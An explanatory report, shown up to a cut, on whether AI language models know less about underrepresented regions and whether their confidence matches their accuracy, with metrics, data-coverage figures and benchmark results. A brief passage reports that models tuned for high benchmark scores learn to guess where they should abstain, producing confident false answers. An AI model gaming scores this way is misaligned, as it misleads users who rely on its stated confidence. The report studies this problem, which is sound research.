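# Do AI models know less about underrepresented regions, and do they recognise it?

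## What it means for a model to know what it does not know

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies train them on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and in the process the models learn facts such as capital cities, election dates and national fertility rates. Many people now ask a chatbot for facts they would once have looked up.

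An *underrepresented region* is a country or area with little text in the training data relative to its population. Models answer questions about such regions less accurately than questions about France or the United States. This would matter less if models recognised when their answers were doubtful, because a reader who is warned about an answer is likely to check it. Without a warning, the reader may copy a confident but doubtful answer into a school essay or a clinic's planning document. It is an open question whether a model that knows less about Chad than about France is also worse at recognising when it does not know something about Chad.

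A model's *self-knowledge* is how well its confidence, hedging and refusals match what it actually knows. Here, a model "knows" a fact if it gives the right answer when asked, which does not imply that it is aware of anything.

### Knowing a fact and knowing whether one knows it

Recognising which questions you can answer is a separate skill from knowing many answers, so a person who has read little history can still be a good judge of which quiz questions to skip. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, looked for this skill in models built by the AI company Anthropic. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and measured the probability it gave to that answer being true. They also trained an add-on to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would answer correctly over repeated attempts. This measure allowed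 for partial knowledge, such as a fact the model gets right three times in ten.

Large models did well at both tasks, but the add-on's probabilities became unreliable on kinds of questions it had not been trained on. Kadavath and colleagues also noted that the add-on might have learned how hard a question is in general rather than what this particular model knows. When they compared two models of similar ability but different training data, each predicted its own successes only somewhat better than the other's.

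A model that judged questions by how hard they sound could be overconfident about underrepresented regions. "Who is the mayor of the capital?" sounds easy for any country, so the model would be as sure of its answer for N'Djamena as for Paris.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. The *token probability* method uses these probabilities to measure a model's confidence in its answer. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026), a study of open models in English and 16 African languages, applied it to multiple-choice questions by rescaling the probabilities of the answer letters to add up to one and using the figure for the chosen letter. Open answers are harder to measure because the probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as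 "Washington" and "George Washington". Companies behind commercial models also often don't release these probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*.

A model can give an answer a high token probability and still often be wrong. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that a Qwen model gave its answer a probability above 99% on 68.9% of the English questions, and about two thirds of those answers were right. It passed the same threshold on 54.6% of the Arabic questions, and barely more than half of those answers were right.

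*Verbalised confidence* is the confidence a model states, in words or as a percentage. It works with any chatbot, and it is the only one of these signals that an ordinary user is likely to see. Its reliability can depend on whether the model is asked before or after it answers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked two commercial models how likely they were to solve a problem, telling them not to attempt it yet. After they had solved it, Kale showed them their own answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. On mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's forecasts were no better than chance at distinguishing the problems it would get right from those it would get wrong, but its judgements after answering were far better. Stated percentages may also partly reflect the wording of the prompt or how the model follows instructions, which would make them a weaker measure of its actual uncertainty,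 as ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge.

*Self-consistency* measures a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times, with some randomness switched on, and counting how often the answers agree. Grimbly drew ten answers per question. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, drew a hundred in *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, adding that it should answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Someone who saw only one of these answers might think the model knew the date, but the disagreement between them shows that it did not. The method fails when a model repeats the same mistake every time, and it costs several times as much as asking once.

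Results for one signal do not carry over to another. The prompt can also change the answer. On the African-language questions in Grimbly's main test, the token-probability and verbalised-confidence prompts led to the same option only 73% of the time.

### Calibration

Testers can judge any confidence signal in more than one way. One is *calibration*, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right.

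The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. For each bin the tester takes the distance between the average confidence and the share of right answers, then averages these distances, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and the sum runs over all bins. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, then gives another 40 at 50% confidence and gets 20 (50%) right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, where zero is the best possible score.

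The ECE has two weaknesses that cause problems later in this report. First, it depends on how the tester draws the bins. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten bins of equal width, while Grimbly used 15 with equal numbers of answers, so small differences between papers mean little. Second, it has no sign, so an underconfident model can score as badly as an overconfident one. The *calibration gap*, which is average confidence minus accuracy, solves the second problem because it is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. However, errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the gap, so the ECE is never smaller than the size of the gap and may be much larger.

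Many papers also report the *Brier score*, the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The score doesn't require bins, and it rewards a model both for calibration and for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and always reports 25% gets 0.1875. Five of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested did worse than that. Their single human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, got 70.5% right, compared with 82.7% for the most accurate model. Even so, the two had nearly the same Brier score, 0.105 for the volunteer and 0.103 for the model.

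### Ranking

A doctor deciding which of a model's answers to double-check needs the model to be good at *ranking*, which means giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as one half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the confidence is no better than a coin toss at telling right answers from wrong ones, and an AUROC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

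With few answers, one can calculate the AUROC by hand. If a model gives three right answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, pairing each right answer with each wrong one makes six pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Calibration and ranking can move in opposite directions, even in one model. When Kale asked GPT-5.4 for its confidence after it had answered, the model was better calibrated on trivia (ECE 0.194, versus 0.315 on mathematics) but better at picking out its own mistakes on mathematics (AUROC 0.751, versus 0.606 on trivia). A few papers, including *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), use the word "calibration" for ranking.

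AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so any correction that shifts the scores but keeps their order does not change AUROC. Such a correction can make a model well calibrated without making it any better at flagging its errors.

AUROC also has a limit, since confidence may rank answers worse on hard questions simply because the model has less information to draw on. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes how psychologists handle the same problem when they study human confidence. They estimate how well a person performs the task (d′) and how well the person's confidence separates right from wrong responses (meta-d′), then divide meta-d′ by d′. A ratio below 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong responses less well than the person's performance would predict.

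Other measures use the *risk–coverage curve*, in which the tester sorts answers from most to least confident and tracks the error rate as less confident answers are included. Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026), in *Does System One Transfer?*, averaged the error rate along this curve for Jev, a commercial text classifier, on regional languages of Indonesia. Jev's ECE was no higher in these languages than in Indonesian, but its average error rate along the curve was higher. That average also rises whenever accuracy falls, even if the ordering stays as good, so a higher average does not by itself show that Jev ranks its answers less well by confidence.

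Grimbly uses the same curve to calculate a more practical measure, the *answered share*. This is the largest share of questions a model can answer, starting with those it is most confident about, while keeping its error rate under a set limit. Grimbly sets the limit at the model's error rate in English. An answered share of 0.4 means the model would have to decline to answer the 60% of questions it is least sure of to keep its error rate as low as it is in English.

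### Abstention

*Abstention* means declining to answer, or saying that one does not know. An operator can impose it by blocking answers below some level of confidence, or the model can abstain unprompted. Most models abstain too rarely, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. On a typical test, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Any guess that might be right therefore scores better on average than abstaining, so developers who tune their models for high scores end up with models that guess.

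Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, built a test that grades differently. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked 6,000 specialist questions and told the models beforehand that abstaining was better than being wrong. Their *hallucination rate* is the share of questions answered wrongly out of all those the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

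If graders give no partial marks, the middle term drops out. Other sources often use "hallucination" to mean any plausible falsehood, and may calculate a "hallucination rate" as a share of all answers, which gives a very different number.

Jackson and colleagues also report an *Omniscience Index*, which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions. A guess with probability p of being right adds 2p − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

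In their results, the models that answered more questions correctly were not always better at declining the ones they couldn't answer. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. This means GPT-5 answered about 49 of every 100 questions wrongly and Haiku about 22. The pattern still holds for newer models. On the current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, but two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by a small model called LFM3-1.7B at 8%.

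Hedging is hard to classify because it falls between answering and abstaining. One question in OpenAI's SimpleQA test is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. A reply that names the right player, then adds a wrong one with the words "but I am not totally sure", counts as incorrect. This rule makes sense for grading, but it gives no credit for a warning the user might have found useful.

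### Two countries, one model

Suppose someone asks a model 100 questions about country A, which is well documented, and 100 about country B, which is not.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 40 |
| Abstained | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong | 15 | 45 |
| Hallucination rate | 15/20 = 75% | 45/60 = 75% |
| Wrong answers among those given | 15/95 = 16% | 45/85 = 53% |
| Omniscience Index | 65 | −5 |

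For both countries, the model makes up an answer three times out of four when it lacks one. By this measure, it recognises what it does not know equally well for each. But people asking about B still get three times as many wrong answers as people asking about A, and more than half of the answers the model gives them are false.

Suppose the tester now requires a best guess and a confidence for every question, and the guesses the model would have withheld are all wrong. Accuracy stays at 80% for A and 40% for B. Suppose also that average confidence on A is 0.85, which exceeds accuracy by 0.05. If average confidence on B is 0.45, the gap there is also 0.05. The model knows half as much about B, but its confidence has fallen to match. If average confidence on B is 0.75, the gap is 0.35, so the model knows less about B and is also far more overconfident about it. Both cases are consistent with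 the table above, so hallucination rates alone can't distinguish them.

Averages don't show whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If the model reports 90% confidence on each of its 40 right answers about B and 80% on each of the 60 wrong ones, it is very overconfident, with an ECE of 0.52, but its AUROC is a perfect 1. A user who ignored every answer below 85% confidence would see only right answers.

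In the final case, the model reports 40% confidence on every question about B. Since 40% of the answers are right, calibration is perfect and the ECE is zero. The AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer ties with every wrong one, so the confidence scores can't separate them. If a clinic accepts an error rate of at most 20%, the model's rate on A, the answered share is zero, since any threshold lets through all the answers or none. If the same answers were perfectly ranked, the clinic could use 50 of them, 40 right and 10 wrong.

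### The language of a question and the place it is about

Asking a model about Chad in English tests what it knows about a thinly documented place, while asking it about American history in Swahili tests whether it can use what it knows about a well documented place in another language. Much research on "multilingual" confidence takes the second approach, because translating an existing English test is cheaper than writing a new one. The main test in Grimbly's study, for instance, consists of English exam questions that professionals translated into African languages. A poor result on that test is little evidence of how models handle facts about Africa.

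A wrong answer alone also doesn't show which problem caused it. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) compiled 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages and found that models often recall a fact in one language but not in another. Someone who asked only in the weaker language would conclude that the model had never learned the fact.

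To tell a language obstacle from missing knowledge, a tester has to vary both the language and the country. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 questions about official statistics, such as a country's total fertility rate. They asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa, which makes 1,500 items per model. If a model gets the Nigerian rate right in English but wrong in Yorùbá, language is the obstacle. If it gets the British rate right but the Nigerian one wrong in every language, the more likely explanation is that it never learned the Nigerian figure. Across the eight models, accuracy in English was about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on those about Britain or the United States. This gap was more than three times the drop in accuracy when the Nigerian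 questions were asked in Yorùbá instead of English. Because the grading counts a refusal as an error, the results don't show whether models recognise what they don't know.

Kale made a similar separation when studying confidence, using Marathi, a language of western India. One set of questions was translated from English tests, which changed the language but not the knowledge tested. The other set was 201 questions about local events, which native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports.

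### Underrepresented regions and the Global South

*Data coverage* is the amount of training text about a place or in a language. A region is underrepresented when there is little training text about it relative to its population. Much of the debate instead refers to the Global South, meaning the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. The term usually follows the list of developing economies in *Country classification*, kept by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The list covers Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia (except Israel, Japan and South Korea) and Oceania (except Australia and New Zealand).

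"Global South" began as a political term. Patrick and Huggins (2023), in *The Term "Global South" Is Surging. It Should Be Retired*, trace it to the American activist Carl Oglesby, who apparently coined it in 1969. It spread after 1980, when an international commission under the former West German chancellor Willy Brandt divided the world into a richer North and a poorer South. Patrick and Huggins object that it lumps together some 130 countries with little in common. When they wrote, income per head, adjusted for prices, was $28,150 in Malaysia and $3,250 in Zambia. The term also fits geography poorly, since India lies entirely north of the equator. Hogan and Patrick (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Global South*, explain the term's revival by lasting frustration with an unequal world order, which countries in the group share whatever their incomes.

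The term "Global South" is also poorly suited to questions about language models because it groups countries by development, not by how much is written about them. China is on the UNCTAD list, yet few countries have more written about them, while a remote rural county in a rich country may have hardly any text about it. An average over the Global South therefore mixes places that models have learned a lot about with places they have learned little about, and can hide the differences in data coverage that a study is meant to find.

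## How thinly training data covers some regions

Data coverage is hard to measure. No major AI company publishes how much of its training text is about a country such as Chad, so researchers count things that are easier to see, such as the language of a web page, the country code in its address, or the home country of the organisation that compiled a dataset. All these counts show large gaps, but they measure different things, so a place can have poor coverage on one and tolerable coverage on another.

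### Languages on the web

Many training sets begin with the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. Its software guesses the main language of each page. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, list the results of one 2026 crawl for 30 languages, alongside the number of people who speak each. These are some of them:

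| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% |
| Finnish | 5.5 | 0.37% |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049% |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% |
| Maltese | 0.52 | 0.003% |

Tamil has over a hundred times as many speakers as Basque but no larger a share of pages. Some of that shortfall may be a counting error, since Burkert and colleagues warn that the software probably misses pages in non-Latin scripts. Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, has 25 times as many speakers as Maltese but about the same share of pages. That error wouldn't explain Kinyarwanda's shortfall, because it uses the Latin alphabet.

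Widely spoken languages can also be underrepresented. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English accounts for 42.1% of Common Crawl pages but 18.5% of the world's speakers, while Chinese accounts for 5.6% of pages and 14.3% of speakers, and Arabic for 0.7% and 4.1%. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English.

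Wikipedia, another standard source of training text, has a similar imbalance. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), 53 of the 341 languages with an active Wikipedia are African. Together they have under 5% of its 65 million articles, while German alone has 4.6%.

These figures are for languages, and a language can be scarce online even when its speakers' country is fairly well covered. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but only 0.01% of the pages, which Burkert and colleagues attribute to the dominance of English on the Philippine web. A model trained on hardly any Tagalog could still learn a good deal about the Philippines from those English pages.

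### Text by place

Common Crawl also sorts pages by the ending of their web address. In its 2026 crawls, European endings account for 29.7% of pages, Asian endings 8.9%, South American endings 3.0% and African endings 0.6%. European endings have almost 50 times as many pages as African ones, though Africa has about twice as many people as Europe. Africa's share has risen from 0.4% in 2018.

The method leaves out the roughly 45% of pages with addresses ending in .com or .net, which belong to no country. North America gets only 1.6% because most American sites use these endings, and a Kenyan newspaper with a .com address is missed for the same reason. A country ending also identifies the site's country rather than the subject of its pages. British sites publish articles about Malawi, and Nigerian sites publish many about English football.

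Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, tried to match more pages to a country by using more of each web address. They worked with FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training collections drawn from Common Crawl that together hold 30.9 billion documents. Their program looked up each site in a table of regional clues and searched the rest of the address for hints such as "/uk". It still matched only 26% of the documents to a country. British English was the largest combination of language and country, with 1.33 billion documents. Chichewa in Malawi, where it is the most widely spoken language, had 546 documents.

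Even when the program could assign a document to a country, the label was rough. Where a page declared its own country setting, the program's most trusted labels matched it only 41% of the time. A large number of documents can also overstate how well a country is covered. Al Ghussin and colleagues examined 5,954 combinations of language and country in detail, and in a third of them more than half the documents came from a single web domain. In 83 combinations, all the documents came from one domain, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translation. Such a site might add thousands of pages in a language but hardly any facts about the country.

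An earlier version of the analysis used only about a fiftieth of the English text, and the Caribbean seemed to be missing from the data. Including all the English documents closed the gap. For regions like this, someone who searched only for text in local languages would badly underestimate how much text about the region a model could have been trained on.

Wikipedia also covers the world unevenly. *Alignment Debt* (2025) summarises mapping studies in which North America and Western Europe account for a large share of the articles tied to a location, while much of Africa has few. In *Digital Divisions of Labor and Informational Magnetism* (2015), Graham, Straumann and Hogan found that participation in editing was highly uneven across countries, and that editors in poorer regions tended to write about richer ones instead of their own. New editors in a poorer region may therefore add less text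 about it than one would expect.

### Who makes the datasets

After a model has learned from web text, its developers usually train it further on smaller collections of questions, instructions and conversations, a stage called post-training. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research collective, traced who compiled over 3,700 text datasets of this sort, along with about 200 speech and video datasets. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that organisations in North America and Europe made the datasets containing 93% of the text. African and South American organisations accounted for under 0.2% of the material in each medium. The number of countries involved had grown since 2013, but the overall concentration had not changed significantly.

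*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) cites this audit as showing that under 0.2% of data originates in South America. It suggests that models know less about some regions probably because the main training text contains so little data from them. The audit is weak support for this because Longpre and colleagues recorded where each organisation has its headquarters, so a set of questions about Peru counts as American if a Californian company wrote it. Their text datasets are also for post-training, whereas a model learns most of its facts from the much larger body of text it is trained on first. South America's share of Common Crawl pages is an imperfect measure but a more relevant one, and at 3.0% it is at least 15 times as high.

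*AtlasNLP* (2026) catalogues which countries appear in datasets for language technology. The United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany account for 36.4% of the links between datasets and countries. Of 197 countries, 121 have ten datasets or fewer and 39 have none.

### What outsiders cannot check

None of these sources shows what ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini were trained on. *Alignment Debt* notes that the makers of recent commercial models have withheld the composition of their training data. Researchers can inspect the raw web, but they can't see which parts of it a company kept, repeated or left out.

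Those choices can matter as much as the crawl. When Almeida and colleagues built a Portuguese training set, one method of extracting text from web pages gave about 100 billion tokens per crawl and another gave about 45 billion. Removing duplicates then cut 40% of the pages. One common set of quality rules would have discarded about a further 20%, and a stricter set about 43%. Rules designed for English could remove even more of a smaller language. But a laboratory might license foreign newspapers or deliberately repeat scarce text, and Longpre and colleagues accept that private datasets may fill some of the gaps they found.

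Outsiders therefore can't establish that a commercial model gets a question about Chad wrong because its training data contained too little about the country. The best evidence linking scarce data to gaps in knowledge comes from models with public training data, and from patterns in the questions models fail to answer.

### From scarce text to missing facts

Models tend to recall more about wealthier countries, but a country's wealth can affect a model only through the training text. The more direct question is how often a fact has to appear there before a model can recall it.

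In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The model BLOOM got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten such documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000. Well-known facts might simply be easier, so they also retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for some of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell, which is good evidence that the documents themselves improved accuracy.

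For *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues wrote roughly 14,000 questions and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Larger models did better than smaller ones on popular subjects, but only a little better on obscure ones.

Models have improved greatly since then, but *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, November 2026) still finds large gaps in their knowledge. The researchers collected 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia. They used a separate model to write a question about each fact in Arabic and another in English, then drew eight answers to every question from each of the five open models they were testing. They labelled a fact "known" to a model if at least 75% of the model's answers were right, "unknown" if fewer than 25% were, and "weak" in between.

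The share of facts a model did not know ranged from 67%, for gpt-oss-120B in English, to 93%, for Llama 3.1 8B in Arabic. Even for the most popular tenth of the facts, every model's unknown share was at least 58%. Gemma 4 31B has more than twice as many parameters as the 12B version and knew almost twice as many facts in Arabic, but it still did not know 83% of the facts. Asking in English helped only modestly, so the language of the question was not the main obstacle.

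Developers of open models routinely train on Wikipedia, so many of the facts probably appeared in these models' training data at least once, but that was rarely enough for the models to answer correctly. Depending on the model, 91% to 98% of the unknown facts never got a correct answer in eight attempts. A model might still store a fact that ordinary questions don't retrieve, but this makes little difference to the person asking.

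The models also failed on largely the same facts. For pairs of models from different developers, 75% to 91% of the facts that at least one model did not know were unknown to both. Of the facts that at least one model knew, only 16% to 61% were known to both. Some overlap in unknown facts is expected by chance, and two models that each missed 80% of the facts at random would have an overlap of 67%. The observed overlap was above chance for every pair, but only by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6. Aijaz and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a shared gap in training data, which would mean that a user can't fill the gap by asking a second chatbot. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not inspect the training data to confirm it.

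The study shows how little these models know about rarely mentioned subjects, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show how much worse they do on Arab ones. Obscure facts about French villages might be just as unknown to them. The study also covers only open models with up to 120 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models may know more. The automatic grading had an error rate of 5% to 13%, mostly from rejecting correct answers, so the true shares of unknown facts are probably somewhat lower than reported.

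Aijaz and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read a model's internal state just before it answered. In the three models they tried, the classifier separated facts the model knew from facts it never got right with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. This test left out half-known facts, which are harder to classify. Even so, the internal states strongly indicated when a model didn't know a fact, though its answers often gave no sign of this. Llama 3.1 hedged in at least one of its eight answers for 51.5% of the facts it did not know in Arabic, but for only 5.0% of those it did not know in English. The other four models tested for hedging also hedged more in Arabic.

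### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives a mathematical reason why a model that has completed only its first stage of training makes up facts it has not learned. The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

The *seen-once rate* is the share of statements about a region in the training data whose fact appears exactly once. It comes from an old statistical method for estimating how much one has not yet seen. If you remove a statement at random, its fact disappears from the data only if no other statement repeats it. The seen-once rate is therefore the chance that the removed statement would have been new to the model. It is also a good estimate of the chance that the next statement anyone makes about the region will be new.

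Training pushes a model to produce statements about as often as they occur in real text. Kalai and Vempala call a model that does this "calibrated", a term that describes the text it generates, not the confidence it expresses to a user. If 40% of new statements about a region contain facts that are not in the training data, about 40% of a calibrated model's statements about that region will also make claims that are not in the data. But the model cannot distinguish true claims of this kind from plausible false ones. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so nearly all of these claims will be false, and the model's error rate will be close to the seen-once rate.

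Kalai and colleagues (2025) extended the result to questions and answers, and allowed for a model that says "I don't know". In simplified form, their bound is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − δ − (a term that shrinks as the training set grows)

Here s is the seen-once rate, E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, and δ is how far the model is from calibrated. With 364 wrong dates, 2/E is about half a percentage point. For yes-or-no questions the bound is useless, since a blind guess is right half the time. The last term shrinks slowly as the number of statements grows, and for a small set it can cancel the bound. For a single region, the seen-once rate is therefore better treated as an estimate of the error rate than as a guarantee.

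A model can avoid making things up by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never fabricates if it answers only a fixed list of questions and responds "I don't know" to all others.

### Two invented regions

A hypothetical training set contains 10 million statements of birthdays for people in a well-documented region and 100,000 for people in a thinly documented one. In the first region, 500,000 of the statements are the only mention of that person's birthday, a seen-once rate of 5%. In the second, 40,000 are, a rate of 40%.

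These are shares of statements, not of people. If the other 60,000 statements about the second region give 10,000 people's birthdays six times each, then 40,000 of the 50,000 people in the data, or 80%, appear only once. The estimate assumes users ask about people roughly as often as the training text mentions them. A user who asks about obscure people more often than that will get more wrong answers.

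An ideal model would remember every birthday it has read, even once, and would always answer. About 5% of the questions on the first region and 40% of those on the second would be about people it has never read about. For these people, it would spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, so it would have about 0.3% confidence in its chosen date and be right about 0.3% of the time.

| | Well documented | Thinly documented |
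|---|---|---|
| Seen-once rate | 5% | 40% |
| Accuracy | about 95% | about 60% |
| Average confidence | about 95% | about 60% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0 | 0 |

Real models forget many facts they have read once, as the Arabic study suggests, so their accuracy would be lower. The ideal case still shows that thin data can produce a 35-point accuracy gap between two regions without making the model more overconfident about one than the other. The model's confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, because it is near 100% for facts the model has read and near zero for facts it has not.

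A calibration gap needs a further cause, but that cause can be the same in every region. Suppose post-training leads the model to attach 80% confidence to every guess about a birthday missing from its training data. Because the model guesses eight times as often about the thinly documented region, its average confidence now exceeds its accuracy by about 32 points there, compared with about 4 points in the well-documented region. Other causes could affect some regions more than others. For example, a familiar name might prompt a model to answer when it lacks the relevant facts.

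Ordinary training and testing may do little to correct the problem. If questions are spread across regions in the same proportions as the text, only about one in a hundred concerns the thinly documented region. The model's 32 points of overconfidence on those questions then add about 0.3 points to the average over all questions, so a developer who checked only that average would hardly notice the problem.

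## How much less models know about those regions

Comparing what models know about different countries requires questions that make sense for all of them. Official statistics work well because almost every country has figures for things like unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) used 11 World Bank statistics, including population, maternal mortality and women's share of seats in parliament. It tested 20 models on each statistic for about 200 countries, with 2,225 questions per model. The models all date from 2023, so the size of their errors is out of date, but the test remains useful because it uses the same questions for nearly every country.

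### The same question about 200 countries

An answer to such a question can be slightly wrong or wildly wrong, so Moayeri and colleagues measured the size of each error:

error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's figure, b is the World Bank's, and max(a, b) is the larger of the two. If the World Bank's figure is 800 maternal deaths per 100,000 births and the model's is 400, the error is 400/800 = 0.5. If the model's is 1,600, the error is 800/1,600, which is also 0.5. A perfect answer scores 0, and a figure ten times too high or too low scores 0.9.

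These are the average errors over all models and statistics:

| Group of countries | Mean error |
|---|---|
| North America | 0.316 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.321 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 |
| High-income countries | 0.346 |
| Low-income countries | 0.480 |

An error of 0.316 means the larger figure is about one and a half times the smaller, and an error of 0.461 means it is almost twice as large. Models were therefore often far off even for rich countries, and further off for poor ones.

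Moayeri and colleagues found that the 15 countries with the smallest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the largest were all low-income, with errors nearly three times as big. Each of the 20 models had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions. They also sorted the countries into random groups to see how large a gap chance would produce, and for almost every model the real gap was much larger.

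The averages may understate the difference, because Bermuda raises the average error for North America, which the World Bank defines as Bermuda, Canada and the United States. Medians are less sensitive to such outliers. In a run without GPT-4, the median error was 0.19 for North America and 0.46 for Sub-Saharan Africa.

### How much of the gap comes from the test

Leaving the year out of the questions made little difference, though it could have disadvantaged countries whose figures change quickly. Single-year figures differed from the three-year averages used as correct answers by only 5.6% on average. In the run without GPT-4, the difference in mean error between North America and Sub-Saharan Africa was 0.15 when the question named no year, 0.10 when it named 2021 and 0.17 when it named 2016.

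The wording of the prompt mattered more. Before each question, the model saw an example with the correct figure for Switzerland. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test on the open models with Colombia and then Mali as the example:

| Country in the example | Error, North America | Error, Sub-Saharan Africa | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 0.346 | 0.515 | 0.169 |
| Colombia | 0.356 | 0.485 | 0.129 |
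| Mali | 0.379 | 0.466 | 0.087 |

The paper describes the effect as a slight reduction, but replacing Switzerland with Mali as the example in the prompt cut the gap between regions by about half. One likely reason is that when models don't know a figure, they adjust the one in the example. A Swiss figure is a better starting point for Canada than for Niger, so the original prompt probably helped the models more with rich countries. Even with Mali as the example, the median error was 0.25 for North America and 0.46 for Sub-Saharan Africa, so the choice of example explains only part of the gap.

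A comparison using one model suggests that it did worse on poor countries because of what it remembered, and not because questions about them are harder for anyone, perhaps because official figures are hard to find. Cohere offered the model with and without the ability to search the web before answering. Search reduced its mean error from 0.416 to 0.231, and the difference between its best and worst income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02, so with search it did almost as well for poor countries as for rich ones.

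### News events

A gap on statistics might not extend to things that people talk and write about, since few people could say what share of GDP their own government spends on education. Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) tested models on news events instead, in *TiEBe*. They collected the news reports cited in Wikipedia's yearly lists of notable events, for 22 countries and for the world as a whole, from 2015 to April 2025. They then had the model DeepSeek-V3 write questions about these reports. This produced over 23,000 questions, about 17,000 in English and the rest translations into the countries' own languages. DeepSeek-V3 also graded the answers and agreed with a human grader on 88.5% of a sample of 200.

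Across the nine models tested, accuracy for 12 of the 22 countries was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, and the Democratic Republic of Congo was among the countries furthest behind. Models know little about events after their training data ends, so Almeida and colleagues repeated the comparison using only events before 2023, which all nine models could have read about. The largest gap was still 40 points.

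The figures for individual countries are rough, because some countries have few questions. There are 3,228 about the United States but only 144 in English about the Democratic Republic of Congo and 59 about Papua New Guinea. With 59 questions, chance can move a model's score by more than ten points in either direction. But the overall pattern does not depend on any one country.

Asking in the local language usually made little difference. For 10 of the 16 countries with translated questions, it changed average accuracy by less than 3 points. The large drops came in Amharic, spoken in Ethiopia, and Tok Pisin, spoken in Papua New Guinea. The models already know less about these two countries when asked in English, and asking in these languages lowers accuracy further.

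### Newer models

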